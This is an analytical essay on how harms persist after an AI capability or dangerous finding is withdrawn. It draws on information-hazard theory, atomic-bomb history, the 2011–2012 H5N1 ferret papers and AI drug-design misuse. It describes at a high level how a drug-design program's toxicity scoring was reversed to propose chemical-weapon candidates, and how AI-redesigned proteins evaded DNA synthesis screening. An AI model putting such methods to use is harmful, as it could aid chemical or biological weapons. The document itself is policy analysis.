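# What remains after an AI capability is withdrawn

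## What a withdrawal takes back and what it leaves

A withdrawal ends access to something people could previously use or read. Companies switch off features, research groups take files offline, and governments order products off the market. In artificial intelligence (AI), what is withdrawn is often a model, a program that has learned from data to produce text, images or code. In June 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic withdrew two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A withdrawal can prevent harm because many would-be users have no other way to get what was withdrawn.

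Access is only part of what the public received. The withdrawal followed a demonstration, meaning any event that shows outsiders a capability exists, such as a launch, a paper, a test score or an announcement. Four things from the period before the withdrawal can remain after access ends: proof of feasibility (the knowledge that something can be done, without the knowledge of how), the outputs that users saved, copied files and working methods, and changed beliefs among attackers.

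In an invented case, a company opens a website that needs only one page of a person's handwriting to produce any letter the user wants in the same hand. Nine days later, after banks complain of forged instructions, the company shuts it down. Nobody can use the site any more, but every rival laboratory now knows that one page is enough, which most of their staff had doubted. Users have saved some two million imitation letters. A contractor has kept the model file and the program that cleaned up the scans and picked the best of twenty attempts, and both run on her laptop. Fraudsters who had given up on paper as too slow are writing to banks again, some with older tools that have no connection to the site.

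### How the leftovers do harm

The usual vocabulary for such risks comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Information Hazards* (2011), he defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it, and he sorted the hazards partly by the form in which the information travels. He did not try to work out how common or serious they are, so his categories help with naming a risk but not with judging its size.

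Proof of feasibility is an example of what Bostrom called an idea hazard, where a general idea creates risk even without a detailed specification. He argued that a suitably prepared developer can work out the details, and that sometimes merely demonstrating that something is possible makes it more likely that someone will try to replicate it and succeed. This is partly because a demonstration can make the research worth funding. Suppose a rival values a handwriting imitator at 10 million dollars, expects the research to cost 4 million, and gives it a one-in-five chance of working. The expected return is 2 million, so the rival doesn't fund it. Once the website has run for nine days, the rival may raise that chance to four in five, which brings the expected return to 8 million, and the project goes ahead. The rival has also seen that the system needs one page of input and answers within seconds,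 and these details rule out approaches that it might otherwise have had to try.

How much this helps depends on who is watching. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) points out that the same information can be hazardous in the hands of a rogue state and harmless in those of a would-be bioterrorist, because actors differ in money, time, equipment and tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge is skill that people and teams have not fully written down and can lose when they stop practising. Scientific papers seldom convey it, and Lewis and colleagues thought the need for it might be an important barrier to the misuse of biotechnology. A demonstration conveys even less of it than a paper does.

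Outputs are a data hazard, Bostrom's term for the risk from specific data such as a blueprint. The forged letters can keep deceiving whoever receives them. Developers can also use outputs for distillation, which means training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Two million letters, paired with the samples used to produce them, would make a usable training set. After closing the site, the company produces no more letters, but it can do nothing about the ones already produced. It also would not easily find out if someone trained a model on them. Researchers are still working on ways to tell whether one model descends from another, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by Yoshua Bengio and many co-authors.

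Copied files are data hazards too, and whether a developer can fully withdraw a model depends almost entirely on who holds its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Users of a closed model send requests to the developer's servers and never hold the weights, so the developer can cut everyone off at once. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that no one can roll back all the existing copies. Platforms such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, can take a file down. This significantly hinders many casual misusers, but a motivated person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The developer can fix a closed model for every user, but people who have downloaded an open-weight model don't have to install a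 fix and can remove the safeguards.

People copy working methods as well as files. Much of what an AI product can do depends on its harness, the ordinary software around the model. *Vestrum* (2026), a paper on building such software automatically, describes a harness as the part of the system that determines what the model checks before anyone uses a result, what it retrieves, how to divide a task and what to record for later. *Beyond the Model* (2026), a large study of coding agents, found that good harnesses help mainly by giving the model structured tools and limiting its exploration, rather than through better models alone. Bostrom uses the term "template hazard" for the risk that a competitor may copy the processes or organisational structures that give a firm its edge.

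A copied harness is probably most valuable to developers with weaker models. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites Harness-Bench, a benchmark on which weaker models were more sensitive to their harness. But it also cites *The Scaffold Effect*, a study in which changing the harness altered the number of tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) per solved task by up to a factor of forty, while the share of tasks solved barely changed. On that evidence, a stolen harness might save a rival a good deal of money without adding much ability.

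Changed beliefs are harder to see than a file on a disk. An adversary must search among many ways of doing harm, so anything that draws attention to an effective one shortens the search, even if the facts were already public. Bostrom called this an attention hazard. Lewis and colleagues gave two historical examples. Japan, they wrote, took the public repudiation of biological weapons in the Geneva protocols as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and developed its own. They also wrote that American concern about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme. They relied on a review of past weapons programmes for the first example and a magazine article for the second. Motives are difficult to establish from outside, so the examples make the mechanism plausible but don't show how often it operates.

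In both cases the alarm came from people who wanted less of the weapon, and a withdrawal can have the same effect. Bostrom's signalling hazard covers actions that reveal a hidden quality of the person acting. His examples concern academic reputations, but a developer who pulls a product also reveals a private judgement of how dangerous it is. Bostrom also warned that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. Lewis and colleagues made a similar point about secrecy that arrives late, arguing that a loud public dispute over whether to release a finding advertises it and shows bad actors which approaches the experts fear.

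Defenders lose access along with everyone else. In 2013 researchers identified what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and they published their results without the genetic sequence. Lewis and colleagues argue that this severely restricted the number of groups able to work on a treatment. When other laboratories received strains, their results contradicted the original findings on both how different the sequence was and whether the antitoxins worked. Withholding the sequence had delayed the discovery that the toxin was less dangerous than it first looked.

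### The question to ask of every case

The handwriting site's effect after a year, compared with a world in which nobody had ever shown the capability, depends on what other people were doing at the time. If a second company was four months from launching the same service, most fraudsters would have had it within the year anyway, and the site's main effect was four months of early forgery. If nobody else was trying, nearly everything that followed resulted from those nine days.

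A different comparison, with a world in which the site stayed open, isolates the effect of the withdrawal itself. The two comparisons can lead to different conclusions, because closing the site might spare the banks a year of mass forgery and still leave them far worse off than if it had never opened.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, called the underlying issue counterfactual possession, meaning whether attackers would have acquired the knowledge without the publication. They might discover it themselves, get it from one another, or read it in another paper. A publication most helps people in what they called a Goldilocks zone, who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in that zone depends on what was released. A strong scientific insight helps very capable groups that could not quite reach it alone.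 Code helps less skilled people, since experts could rebuild it from the paper, and weights help people who cannot afford to train a model.

All this is hard to measure, because rivals may have been close already and their later behaviour does not show whether they were. In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced a text generator, GPT-2, and held back the weights of its larger versions for fear of misuse. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version. They wanted to show, as Shevlane and Dafoe recount, that a malicious actor could easily do the same and that partial publication was therefore futile. Their replication is good evidence that withholding the weights delayed people with their skills only briefly, but because they were copying something they had read about, it is not evidence that anyone would have built the model without OpenAI's announcement.

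The best general guide to how close rivals are is the time between a capability appearing in one model and an equivalent appearing in another, usually an open-weight one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August, put the gap at only several months. With a gap that short, an attacker who simply waits can expect an open-weight equivalent of many withdrawn capabilities within a year.

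These figures describe general performance and may be wrong for the one dangerous ability at issue. They were also measured while leaders were showing followers what works. If followers move fast partly because of those demonstrations, the short lag doesn't reliably show how long they would have taken without them. Copies are also hard to track. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that as more open models appear and circulate, it becomes difficult to understand how far they have spread, how people use them and with what impact.

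A small difference after a year is also a poor reason for a release. Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers should disregard the possibility that someone else will publish and ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If every laboratory reasons that another will publish next month, all of them publish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises a related problem with marginal risk, the risk a release adds to that already posed by existing models and technologies. Each release in a series can add an acceptable amount of risk while the total rises substantially.

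### Degrees of irreversibility

Bostrom took a strict view of irreversibility in a later paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*: "We can invent but we cannot un-invent" (quoted in The Next Web, 2019). This is right in practice for weights on thousands of private disks. Esvelt (2018) observed in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* that just one well-meaning scientist can release a technological hazard irretrievably. The strict view is less secure for know-how. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would, in a qualified sense, have uninvented the bomb. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, accordingly treats the irreversibility of disarmament as something policy can increase, partly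 by eroding tacit knowledge.

Some harms fade without any policy. A harness written around one model may work badly with its successors, banks learn to telephone before they act on a letter, and fraudsters move on to something else. In other cases, a competitor releases an equivalent, and the forgeries continue but the withdrawn product makes little difference to them. The harm from the first demonstration is then that it made the forgeries possible earlier, which also took away months that defenders could have used to prepare.

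What remains after a withdrawal can also become more dangerous over time. Lewis and colleagues warned that information may become more hazardous when a technique it relies on gets cheaper. Esvelt argued that every new citation of an already public hazard helps make the dangerous details accessible to everyone. A model file that needed a rack of rented processors when it was withdrawn may run on a laptop a few years later.

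## The atomic bomb after 1945: what proof alone gave other states

The atomic bomb is the best-documented case of a capability that its makers revealed to the world and could not take back. The United States destroyed Hiroshima with one on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki with another three days later, and from then on every government knew that such a weapon worked. People commonly argued that this had been the main secret, so secrecy no longer served a purpose. But in documents that the National Security Archive (2025) published, the weapons designer James Frank recalled that many people after the war believed the opposite. They imagined a secret that would fit on a few pieces of paper, which a spy could carry to another country.

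Within days of the bombings, the American government published a book on how it had built the bomb. General Leslie Groves, head of the wartime bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, had asked the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth to write it in advance. According to the Nuclear Museum, Smyth described the laboratories and production sites at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford, and explained the basic physics of fission and the chain reaction. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie writes in *Knowing Machines* that Smyth also named the two materials the project had produced for its bombs, plutonium and uranium-235. Groves withheld technical details but allowed the general account because he thought newspapers would soon piece it together. His critics replied that the general account was the valuable part, since anyone who started with the right approach would work out the details.

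Project staff also tried to withdraw one sentence from the report. The Army's first printing, of about a thousand copies, mentioned an unforeseen problem that had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors. The staff cut that sentence from the edition that Princeton University Press published in September. The Russian translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition, but their version included the deleted sentence word for word. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who examined the translation in 1948, concluded that at least one Soviet expert had gone through the report in great detail. If the cut affected that reader at all, it probably signaled that the sentence was important.

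### What the Soviet Union learned, and from where

The Soviet Union had the idea of an atomic bomb before Hiroshima. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts how much of the science was public before the war. Otto Hahn discovered fission in December 1938 and published almost immediately. Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer then each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. Leo Szilard, who had thought of it years earlier, begged the others to keep quiet, but Joliot-Curie's team published anyway. Soviet physicists independently worked out an essential point about the bomb that the American programme missed for two years. Soviet spies also warned of the Western research, and *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (Mackenzie and Spinardi, 1995) dates Soviet intelligence's knowledge of it to September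 1941.

In 1943 the Soviet programme had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. MacKenzie writes that Stalin's government was not convinced until 1945 that building a bomb was feasible enough to deserve resources on the American scale. The bombings showed that it was, and the programme went almost at once from a modest research effort to the top national priority. The American government had needed persuading too. By Ord's figures, it spent more than a hundred times as much in the three years after it committed itself as in the three years before. Proof of feasibility mainly changed what a state was willing to spend. It is impossible to say how much of the Soviet change came from proof and how much from fear, because watching a rival destroy two cities gave the Soviet government a motive as well as evidence.

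Proof also narrowed the search. The Americans had pursued two materials and two types of bomb in parallel, in case one failed. Once the Soviets knew that both approaches had worked, they could safely concentrate on plutonium at first. MacKenzie thinks this helped the early project considerably.

The Soviet Union got the design for its first atomic bomb through espionage. Von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, says it came from Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, two physicists at Los Alamos who thought an American monopoly too dangerous. He adds that the Soviet designers feared execution if their first test failed, so they tested the Nagasaki design before any of their own. They exploded it on 29 August 1949. According to The New York Review of Books, many Western officers and politicians were sure in 1945 that the Soviets would need many years to build a bomb.

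David Holloway, the leading historian of the Soviet bomb, believes that the stolen secrets saved "months or even years", as Carnegie Corporation (1995) reported. MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular history on a company blog, puts historians' usual estimate at one to two years. Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, wrote that espionage had supplied very important guidelines for research, while Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, said that his staff still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. Both could be right, since a team that knows which approach works still has to carry it out.

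Materials mattered about as much as espionage. Ord cites Kurchatov's estimate that uranium captured in Germany brought forward the start of the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year. That year can't simply be added to the estimate for espionage, because a bomb needs both a design and plutonium. To estimate how much time the Soviets saved by having proof that a bomb could work, we would need to know when Stalin would have funded one without that proof.

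Many people in France thought a bomb too ambitious for any country but a superpower until Britain exploded one in 1952. Two years later, the French government committed itself to building one. China's test in 1964 showed developing countries that they did not need to be highly industrialised to build a bomb. These cases suggest that a demonstration is more persuasive when it comes from someone with similar resources.

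### Three physicists and a library

In the spring of 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, set out to learn how far a newcomer could get toward a bomb without access to secrets. Analysts then used the term "Nth country problem" for the possibility that an unknown number of states might follow the first four nuclear powers. According to the National Security Archive, the laboratory's Nth Country Experiment began with two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who were asked to design a bomb that would significantly affect a small nation's foreign relations. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

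They could read any open literature and get unclassified help with computing and technical questions. They had to avoid classified information and could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because the managers worried that a facial expression might give away an answer.

The managers expected the work to take a year, but it took three person-years, and Dobson and Selden finished their report in December 1966. Their plutonium bomb was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aeroplane or a truck, and the drawings were apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to work from. After their final briefing, Frank told them that the bomb "would have made a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. They might have finished sooner with a simpler uranium design, which they had passed over partly because they found plutonium the more interesting problem.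 Two reviewers remarked that a government might care more about quick results.

The three physicists named two advantages over the wartime scientists: they knew that a bomb could be built, and they had twenty years of publications on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors. The experiment shows that by the mid-1960s these advantages were enough to produce a credible design, but because the physicists had both, it doesn't show how much proof alone contributed.

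A state with a credible design is still far from having a bomb. Nobody built this design, so experienced weapons designers judged it by calculation. According to the report, a plant to produce the plutonium would cost about 60 million dollars to build and some 10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. When asked, Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done as well, since these three were in the top quartile of American PhDs. The three saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing.

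The US Energy Department still withholds much of the report, including the list of published works that the physicists consulted. Every work on the list was unclassified, so the list is a clear example of what Bostrom called an attention hazard.

### Can the knowledge be lost?

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that the world could, in a qualified sense, uninvent the bomb. They thought that people who worry about designs on paper overlook most of the work of building a bomb. In 1942 Oppenheimer expected that three experienced physicists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for Los Alamos called for 38 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later, MacKenzie reports, the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000, many of them solving engineering problems that the physicists had assumed were simple practical matters.

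After four decades of practice, American weapon designers still had not reduced their work to a set of instructions. Those MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed used programs of up to a million lines, yet still counted a prediction within 25 per cent of the measured yield as "pretty good". A newcomer needed about five years to become useful. The country had perhaps fifty to seventy good designers in the late 1980s, and one of them had tried to put what he knew into a classified textbook and given up. Many of the designers interviewed had a reason to stress the need for judgement, because they used it as an argument against a ban on nuclear testing. However, MacKenzie and Spinardi noted that colleagues who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge.

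Other programmes also took years, even with detailed designs, experienced people or equipment. The Soviets had a detailed description of the American bomb and Stalin's full backing, but still took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos and who wrote a manual from memory, but its copy took five years and differed from the original. American officials said China had given Pakistan a proven design, which the Pakistanis then needed several years to master. Iraq bought much of the equipment it needed and searched the literature thoroughly, but its programme, which began in the mid-1970s, had not produced a practical design by 1991. One assessment blamed a "lack of skilled personnel".

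None of this measures how long design alone takes, because almost every programme also had to produce its own plutonium or uranium, and some had more money or urgency than others. Iraq had also lost a reactor to an Israeli air raid in 1981. The first tests outside the United States all seem to have succeeded, and MacKenzie and Spinardi admitted that this counts against the strongest version of their view. They also could not rule out that a group might avoid much of the difficulty if it accepted a crude weapon and could buy the material illicitly. They conceded that people would still believe the bomb was feasible after any period of disarmament, and that this would make reinvention more likely. Their argument is therefore best read as a claim that if the designers died without successors, a state would need years to recover their skill, and other states might notice in time.

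The United States has since lost some of this skill by accident. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The government made it in the 1980s and then closed the plant. When it needed more, it had few records of the process, and many of the experienced staff had retired. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* reports that engineers at Oak Ridge tried repeatedly over several years to duplicate the component and failed. In 2009 GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, reported that the responsible agency had spent $69 million on the problem and that the first refurbished warhead had been delayed from September 2007 to September 2008.

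The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that the audit showed terrible management rather than missing expertise. In answers the Center published, the responsible agency acknowledged that retirements had made the work harder but said it had solved every problem and that the new material was at least as good as the old. Fogbank thus supports a modest version of the uninvention thesis. A production skill lapsed within about 25 years, but a rich state with working laboratories and surviving examples of the product recovered it. A country starting with none of these would presumably take longer.

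### What carries over to software

Ord advises treating the bomb's history as another traveller's account of a nearby land, not as a map of one's own. Much of the difference between the bomb and AI lies in the materials. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists enriched uranium or plutonium first among the things a would-be nuclear state needs, followed by processing plants and a site for building and testing. Separating uranium took about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled some 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore, so they could still slow a rival who knew that a bomb was possible, though not for ever, because low-grade ore is plentiful.

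*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of published comparisons, lists main differences between AI and nuclear technology that include AI's intangible software, its speed of progress, and the dominance of private companies instead of early state control. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) argues that fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread cheaply once their weights are public or the know-how reaches open communities.

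Outsiders therefore face more or fewer of the bomb's barriers depending on what they obtained. If they have seen only a result, as when OpenAI showed what its o1 model could do and hid the method, they still have to train their own model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes this as requiring vast computing resources, sophisticated algorithms and large datasets. If they have the weights, the model is already trained. The same paper discusses leaked weights alongside leaked weapon designs, but on the historical evidence leaked weights are worse, because the Soviets still needed four years and a new industry to build a bomb from a stolen description.

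For the same reason, tacit knowledge protects software less. A rival who wants to build a better model may need years to acquire the developers' skill, which cannot be copied as a file. But someone who only wants to use the model can copy the weights and needs little of that skill.

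## Bird flu and toxic molecules: stopping after the result is known

Research in biology and chemistry lies between the bomb and software, because its findings can spread as text but using them still requires a laboratory and skilled people. Withholding the details of a dangerous discovery may therefore help even after the result is known. Two groups of researchers have tried this publicly, one with bird flu and the other with toxic chemicals.

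### The ferret experiments

In 2011 H5N1 bird flu was devastating bird populations. It had killed more than half of the few people who caught it, but it did not spread between people. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, recalls that scientists and health officials feared it might mutate into a form that did. Nobody knew whether the virus could do this.

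Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, gave an answer at an influenza conference in Malta that September. His team had altered the virus so that it passed between ferrets, the animals flu researchers most often use to stand in for humans, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison had done similar work with similar results. Fouchier called the altered virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", a remark that *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes in its account of the press uproar that followed.

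By then Fouchier had submitted a paper to Science and Kawaoka had submitted one to Nature. The US government, which had funded both projects, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, what the journals should do. The board had no legal power over publication. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, it voted unanimously that neither paper should appear in full, mainly because it thought the benefits to science and public health did not justify the risk of misuse. The government announced the advice on 20 December 2011 in NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011).

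The board wanted the journals to publish the conclusions, so that governments would take the threat of a pandemic seriously, but to leave out the data that would let someone repeat the experiments. It was too late to keep the result itself secret, because everyone who had followed the news from Malta already knew it was possible. According to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), the editors agreed to consider leaving out the data only if the government found a way to give the full details to the flu researchers and surveillance laboratories that needed them.

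On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day pause. They would not create H5N1 viruses that spread more easily among mammals or experiment with live ones that already did. In February the two teams presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting, and both then revised their papers.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March and reversed itself. It unanimously recommended full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper. It also voted 12 to 6 in favour of communicating the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper, after some further scientific clarification. The Scientist reported that Francis Collins, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced on 20 April that he and the health secretary agreed. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May and Science published Fouchier's in June.

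### Why the board changed its mind

The members disagreed first about how much the details would help someone who wanted to cause harm. In the autumn they had believed the papers would enable others to make a dangerous strain. By March Fouchier had clarified that ferrets infected with the altered virus through the air did not die from it. The majority therefore concluded, in NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), that neither paper described a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, and that the information was "not immediately enabling". The six dissenters read the same manuscript and thought the information was immediately enabling. The altered virus appeared to them as harmful as its natural parent, which was known to be highly dangerous to people. The members had also received a classified security briefing, and outsiders cannot tell how much it influenced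 either side.

The board noted that both teams had used well-known techniques. This weakens the case for redaction somewhat, because a good virology laboratory that had heard the news from Malta might have repeated the work without reading either paper. The details would have helped most the people in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, who could follow a published method but not devise one.

The members also disagreed about the benefits. New evidence from the field had persuaded the majority that knowing the specific changes could help laboratories recognise dangerous strains in animals and help governments decide which vaccines to stockpile, although they admitted that both uses needed more research. The minority replied that a virus might evolve differently in nature than in a laboratory. If so, looking for Fouchier's changes could distract surveillance teams from the ones that mattered.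 They added that the existing surveillance system was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

The practical problem was probably as important as either of these. By March the government still had not found a secure way to share the details with only some people, and any such scheme raised difficult legal questions. Without one, redaction meant denying the details to health officials in the countries where the virus was circulating. The majority worried that the United States would seem to be keeping useful information from the people most at risk, and that foreign laboratories would then be less willing to cooperate in a pandemic. Both camps agreed that a system of controlled access was badly needed. Redaction failed in early 2012, when no such system existed, so the vote was not a general verdict on withholding data.

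The researchers extended their 60-day pause by almost eight months and formally ended it in January 2013, a year after it began. The pause had no effect on the two results, which were both published while it was in force, but it kept the leading laboratories from making further strains of this kind for about a year. During that time NIH drafted rules for funding such work and, in December 2012, discussed them with flu researchers from several countries. It issued the rules on 21 February 2013, a few weeks after the pause ended. A voluntary pause also binds only the people who sign it. Three of the leading researchers called for work to resume at a time when, by their own account, the conditions had been met in some countries but not yet in others.

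### Moving the decision to an earlier stage

The board had complained that worrying about misuse should start before a manuscript is ready for publication. US policy since then has mostly followed that advice and tried to control which experiments take place. In March 2012 the government told its funding agencies to look harder at proposals that combined any of 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins with any of seven kinds of experimental effect. Epstein points out that this policy would have flagged the ferret experiments when the teams first proposed them.

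The rules of February 2013 went further for H5N1, requiring a project to meet seven criteria before the health department would fund it. In Epstein's view, the most important was that the virus could have arisen through natural evolution, which he calls the "No Blue Sky" principle. Research on a pathogen that would never appear outside a laboratory prepares the world for a disease that only the research could cause.

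A second pause followed in October 2014, after accidents at leading government laboratories, and this one was compulsory for anyone who wanted federal money. It covered experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Unlike the 60-day pause, it had a condition for ending. Funding would resume once the government had held a broad review and adopted a new policy, which took until December 2017. A later policy, published in May 2024, extended the oversight but left out the "No Blue Sky" principle, which Epstein regards as a serious gap.

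The 2024 policy never took effect. It was due to start on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May the White House ordered officials to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and released on 28 July. It forbids federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that could do significant harm to society and makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, which include making an agent more transmissible and recreating an extinct one. An independent body will review borderline proposals, ideally within 90 days. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, notes that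 earlier frameworks relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new one starts from the possible consequences of the research.

Even some supporters of tighter rules dislike the wording. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, said the policy could be either too loose or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The report says 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 will stay suspended for now. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Agencies have until January 2027 to issue detailed guidance.

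The new policy contains much less about results that already exist. It directs research institutions not to release information that would compromise national security, and it suggests that journals consider a stricter review for risky manuscripts. Its ban applies only to federally funded research, so stopping privately funded work would require a new law. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even the design of a new biological agent, unless a foreign country or institution of concern takes part. A White House office will convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

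### Forty thousand molecules in six hours

A small company had already shown that a worrying computational result requires little equipment. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, in Raleigh, North Carolina, uses AI to look for new drugs. The organisers of a Swiss arms-control conference invited it to speak about how such software might be misused. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) quotes what the company's researchers later wrote: "The thought had never previously struck us."

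The company had a program that proposed new molecules. A scoring system steered it towards molecules likely to have a useful effect in the body and away from those likely to be toxic. For the conference, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues reversed the toxicity scoring so that the program favoured toxic molecules. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that they left it running overnight on a 2015 Mac. It produced 40,000 candidates in less than six hours. These included known chemical weapons and many new molecules predicted to be more toxic than the nerve agent the team had modelled the search on.

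Those results are only predictions. The team did not make or test any of the molecules, or check whether a chemist could make the new ones. Urbina and Ekins were uneasy about having run the program at all and decided not to narrow the list further. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of drug-design methods, says the experiment established how easily someone can redirect such a system, but not how toxic any particular molecule is.

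They published the experiment in Nature Machine Intelligence in March 2022. According to Ekins's later talk, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the Swiss laboratory behind the conference approved the text before submission, the authors removed details themselves, and the editor and reviewers then removed more. The paper led to a White House briefing, invitations from chemical weapons experts and a phone call from the FBI. Ekins still ended his talk by asking whether they should have published it at all.

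### Erasing the molecules

Urbina and his co-authors wrote in the paper that they could easily erase the thousands of molecules but could not delete the knowledge of how to recreate them. Erasing the list was still worth doing, because it was the only product of the experiment that a thief could use without understanding where it came from, and it would have saved him the work of setting up his own program.

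The second half of the remark points to a real difference from the bird flu case. A virologist who heard Fouchier's talk in Malta knew that the virus could adapt, but still had months of laboratory work ahead. The board could therefore redact the method even though the result was known. In the drug company's experiment, explaining what the team did reveals most of how they did it. The missing details would save a competent programmer some time, but similar software and suitable data were already freely available.

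The researchers could not have forgotten their idea, but they could have kept it to themselves. They chose to publish it, and they had a reasonable argument for doing so. If experienced drug designers had never thought of this misuse, hundreds of similar companies probably had not either and were taking no precautions. Someone who already wanted a poison, on the other hand, had good reason to look at software that predicts toxicity. Well-meaning people may therefore have learned more from the warning than attackers did. But that is a guess about what attackers already knew, and the press coverage was wide enough to reach any who had missed the idea.

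Some critics doubted that the molecules mattered much. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past programmes had shown "time and again" that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. She thought it premature to regulate drug-discovery software before someone had shown that it could readily help to produce a weapon. In *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, a 2024 article in EMBO Reports, the chemical weapons specialist Margaret Kosal explains that an attacker also needs materials and expertise to make such a substance and survive handling it. This is difficult even with known chemicals, and harder with new ones because nobody has studied how they behave. Chris Bassil made a similar point in Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*, adding that the same obstacles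 help to explain why AI had not yet produced miracle drugs.

Urbina and his colleagues had anticipated some of this, pointing out that an attacker could order molecules from one of many companies instead of making them himself. They believed these companies faced few if any checks. Elana Fertig, a computational biologist at Johns Hopkins, also thought that rapid design could speed up making a weapon, even if other obstacles remained.

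The critics have the better case on the immediate danger. A group that cannot make a nerve agent chemists have known about for decades gains very little from 40,000 untested alternatives. The experiment would matter more to a state with its own chemists, and more to everyone if manufacturing became easier. If making the substance is the main barrier, it is also the best place to put a control. The authors mostly proposed software measures, such as waiting lists and online access that would let a company limit what users could generate. Those measures would restrict the company's own model but not the free alternatives. A check on orders for physical materials would work whichever software the customer had used.

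### Fixing the flaw before describing it

Biology already has a check of that kind. Companies that make custom DNA screen orders for sequences that code for dangerous proteins. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* describes this as a key choke point because it is where a digital design becomes physical. The screening software largely checks for resemblance to sequences already known to be dangerous. AI design tools can produce a protein with an unfamiliar sequence that may still function like a known dangerous one.

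Wittmann, Alexanian, Bartling and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested whether such redesigned proteins would get past screening. According to heise online's *Study*, they used open-source software to generate more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and submitted them to four commercial screening systems. Thousands passed undetected. They worked only on computers, so nobody knows how many of the variants would work.

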